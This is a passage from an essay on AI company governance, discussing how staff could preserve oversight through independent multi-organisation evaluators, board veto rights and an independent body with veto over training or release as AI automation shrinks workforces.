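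METR could publish a judgement that differed from Anthropic's, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers saw. Auditors also need to interview staff, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people to interview. Staff could ask for evaluators to have contracts that the chief executive can't end early. They could also ask for evaluators from several organisations, because an executive would find it harder to dismiss several groups than one for an unwelcome finding. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic already plans to let in evaluators from several organisations.

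Board rights can include a veto. Employees of large German companies already elect up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. But as an AI company's workforce shrank, fewer people would hold such a right, and it might end up with the few who direct the AI systems. Staff might do better to give a veto over training or release to an independent body whose members need not work at the company.

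Automation could make a company's board less vulnerable to pressure from staff. If OpenAI's directors could have run the models without employees in 2023, they could have ignored the staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return. But a board would still need to control access to the computers. If only the chief executive could give the models instructions, dismissing him would be harder than it was in 2023.
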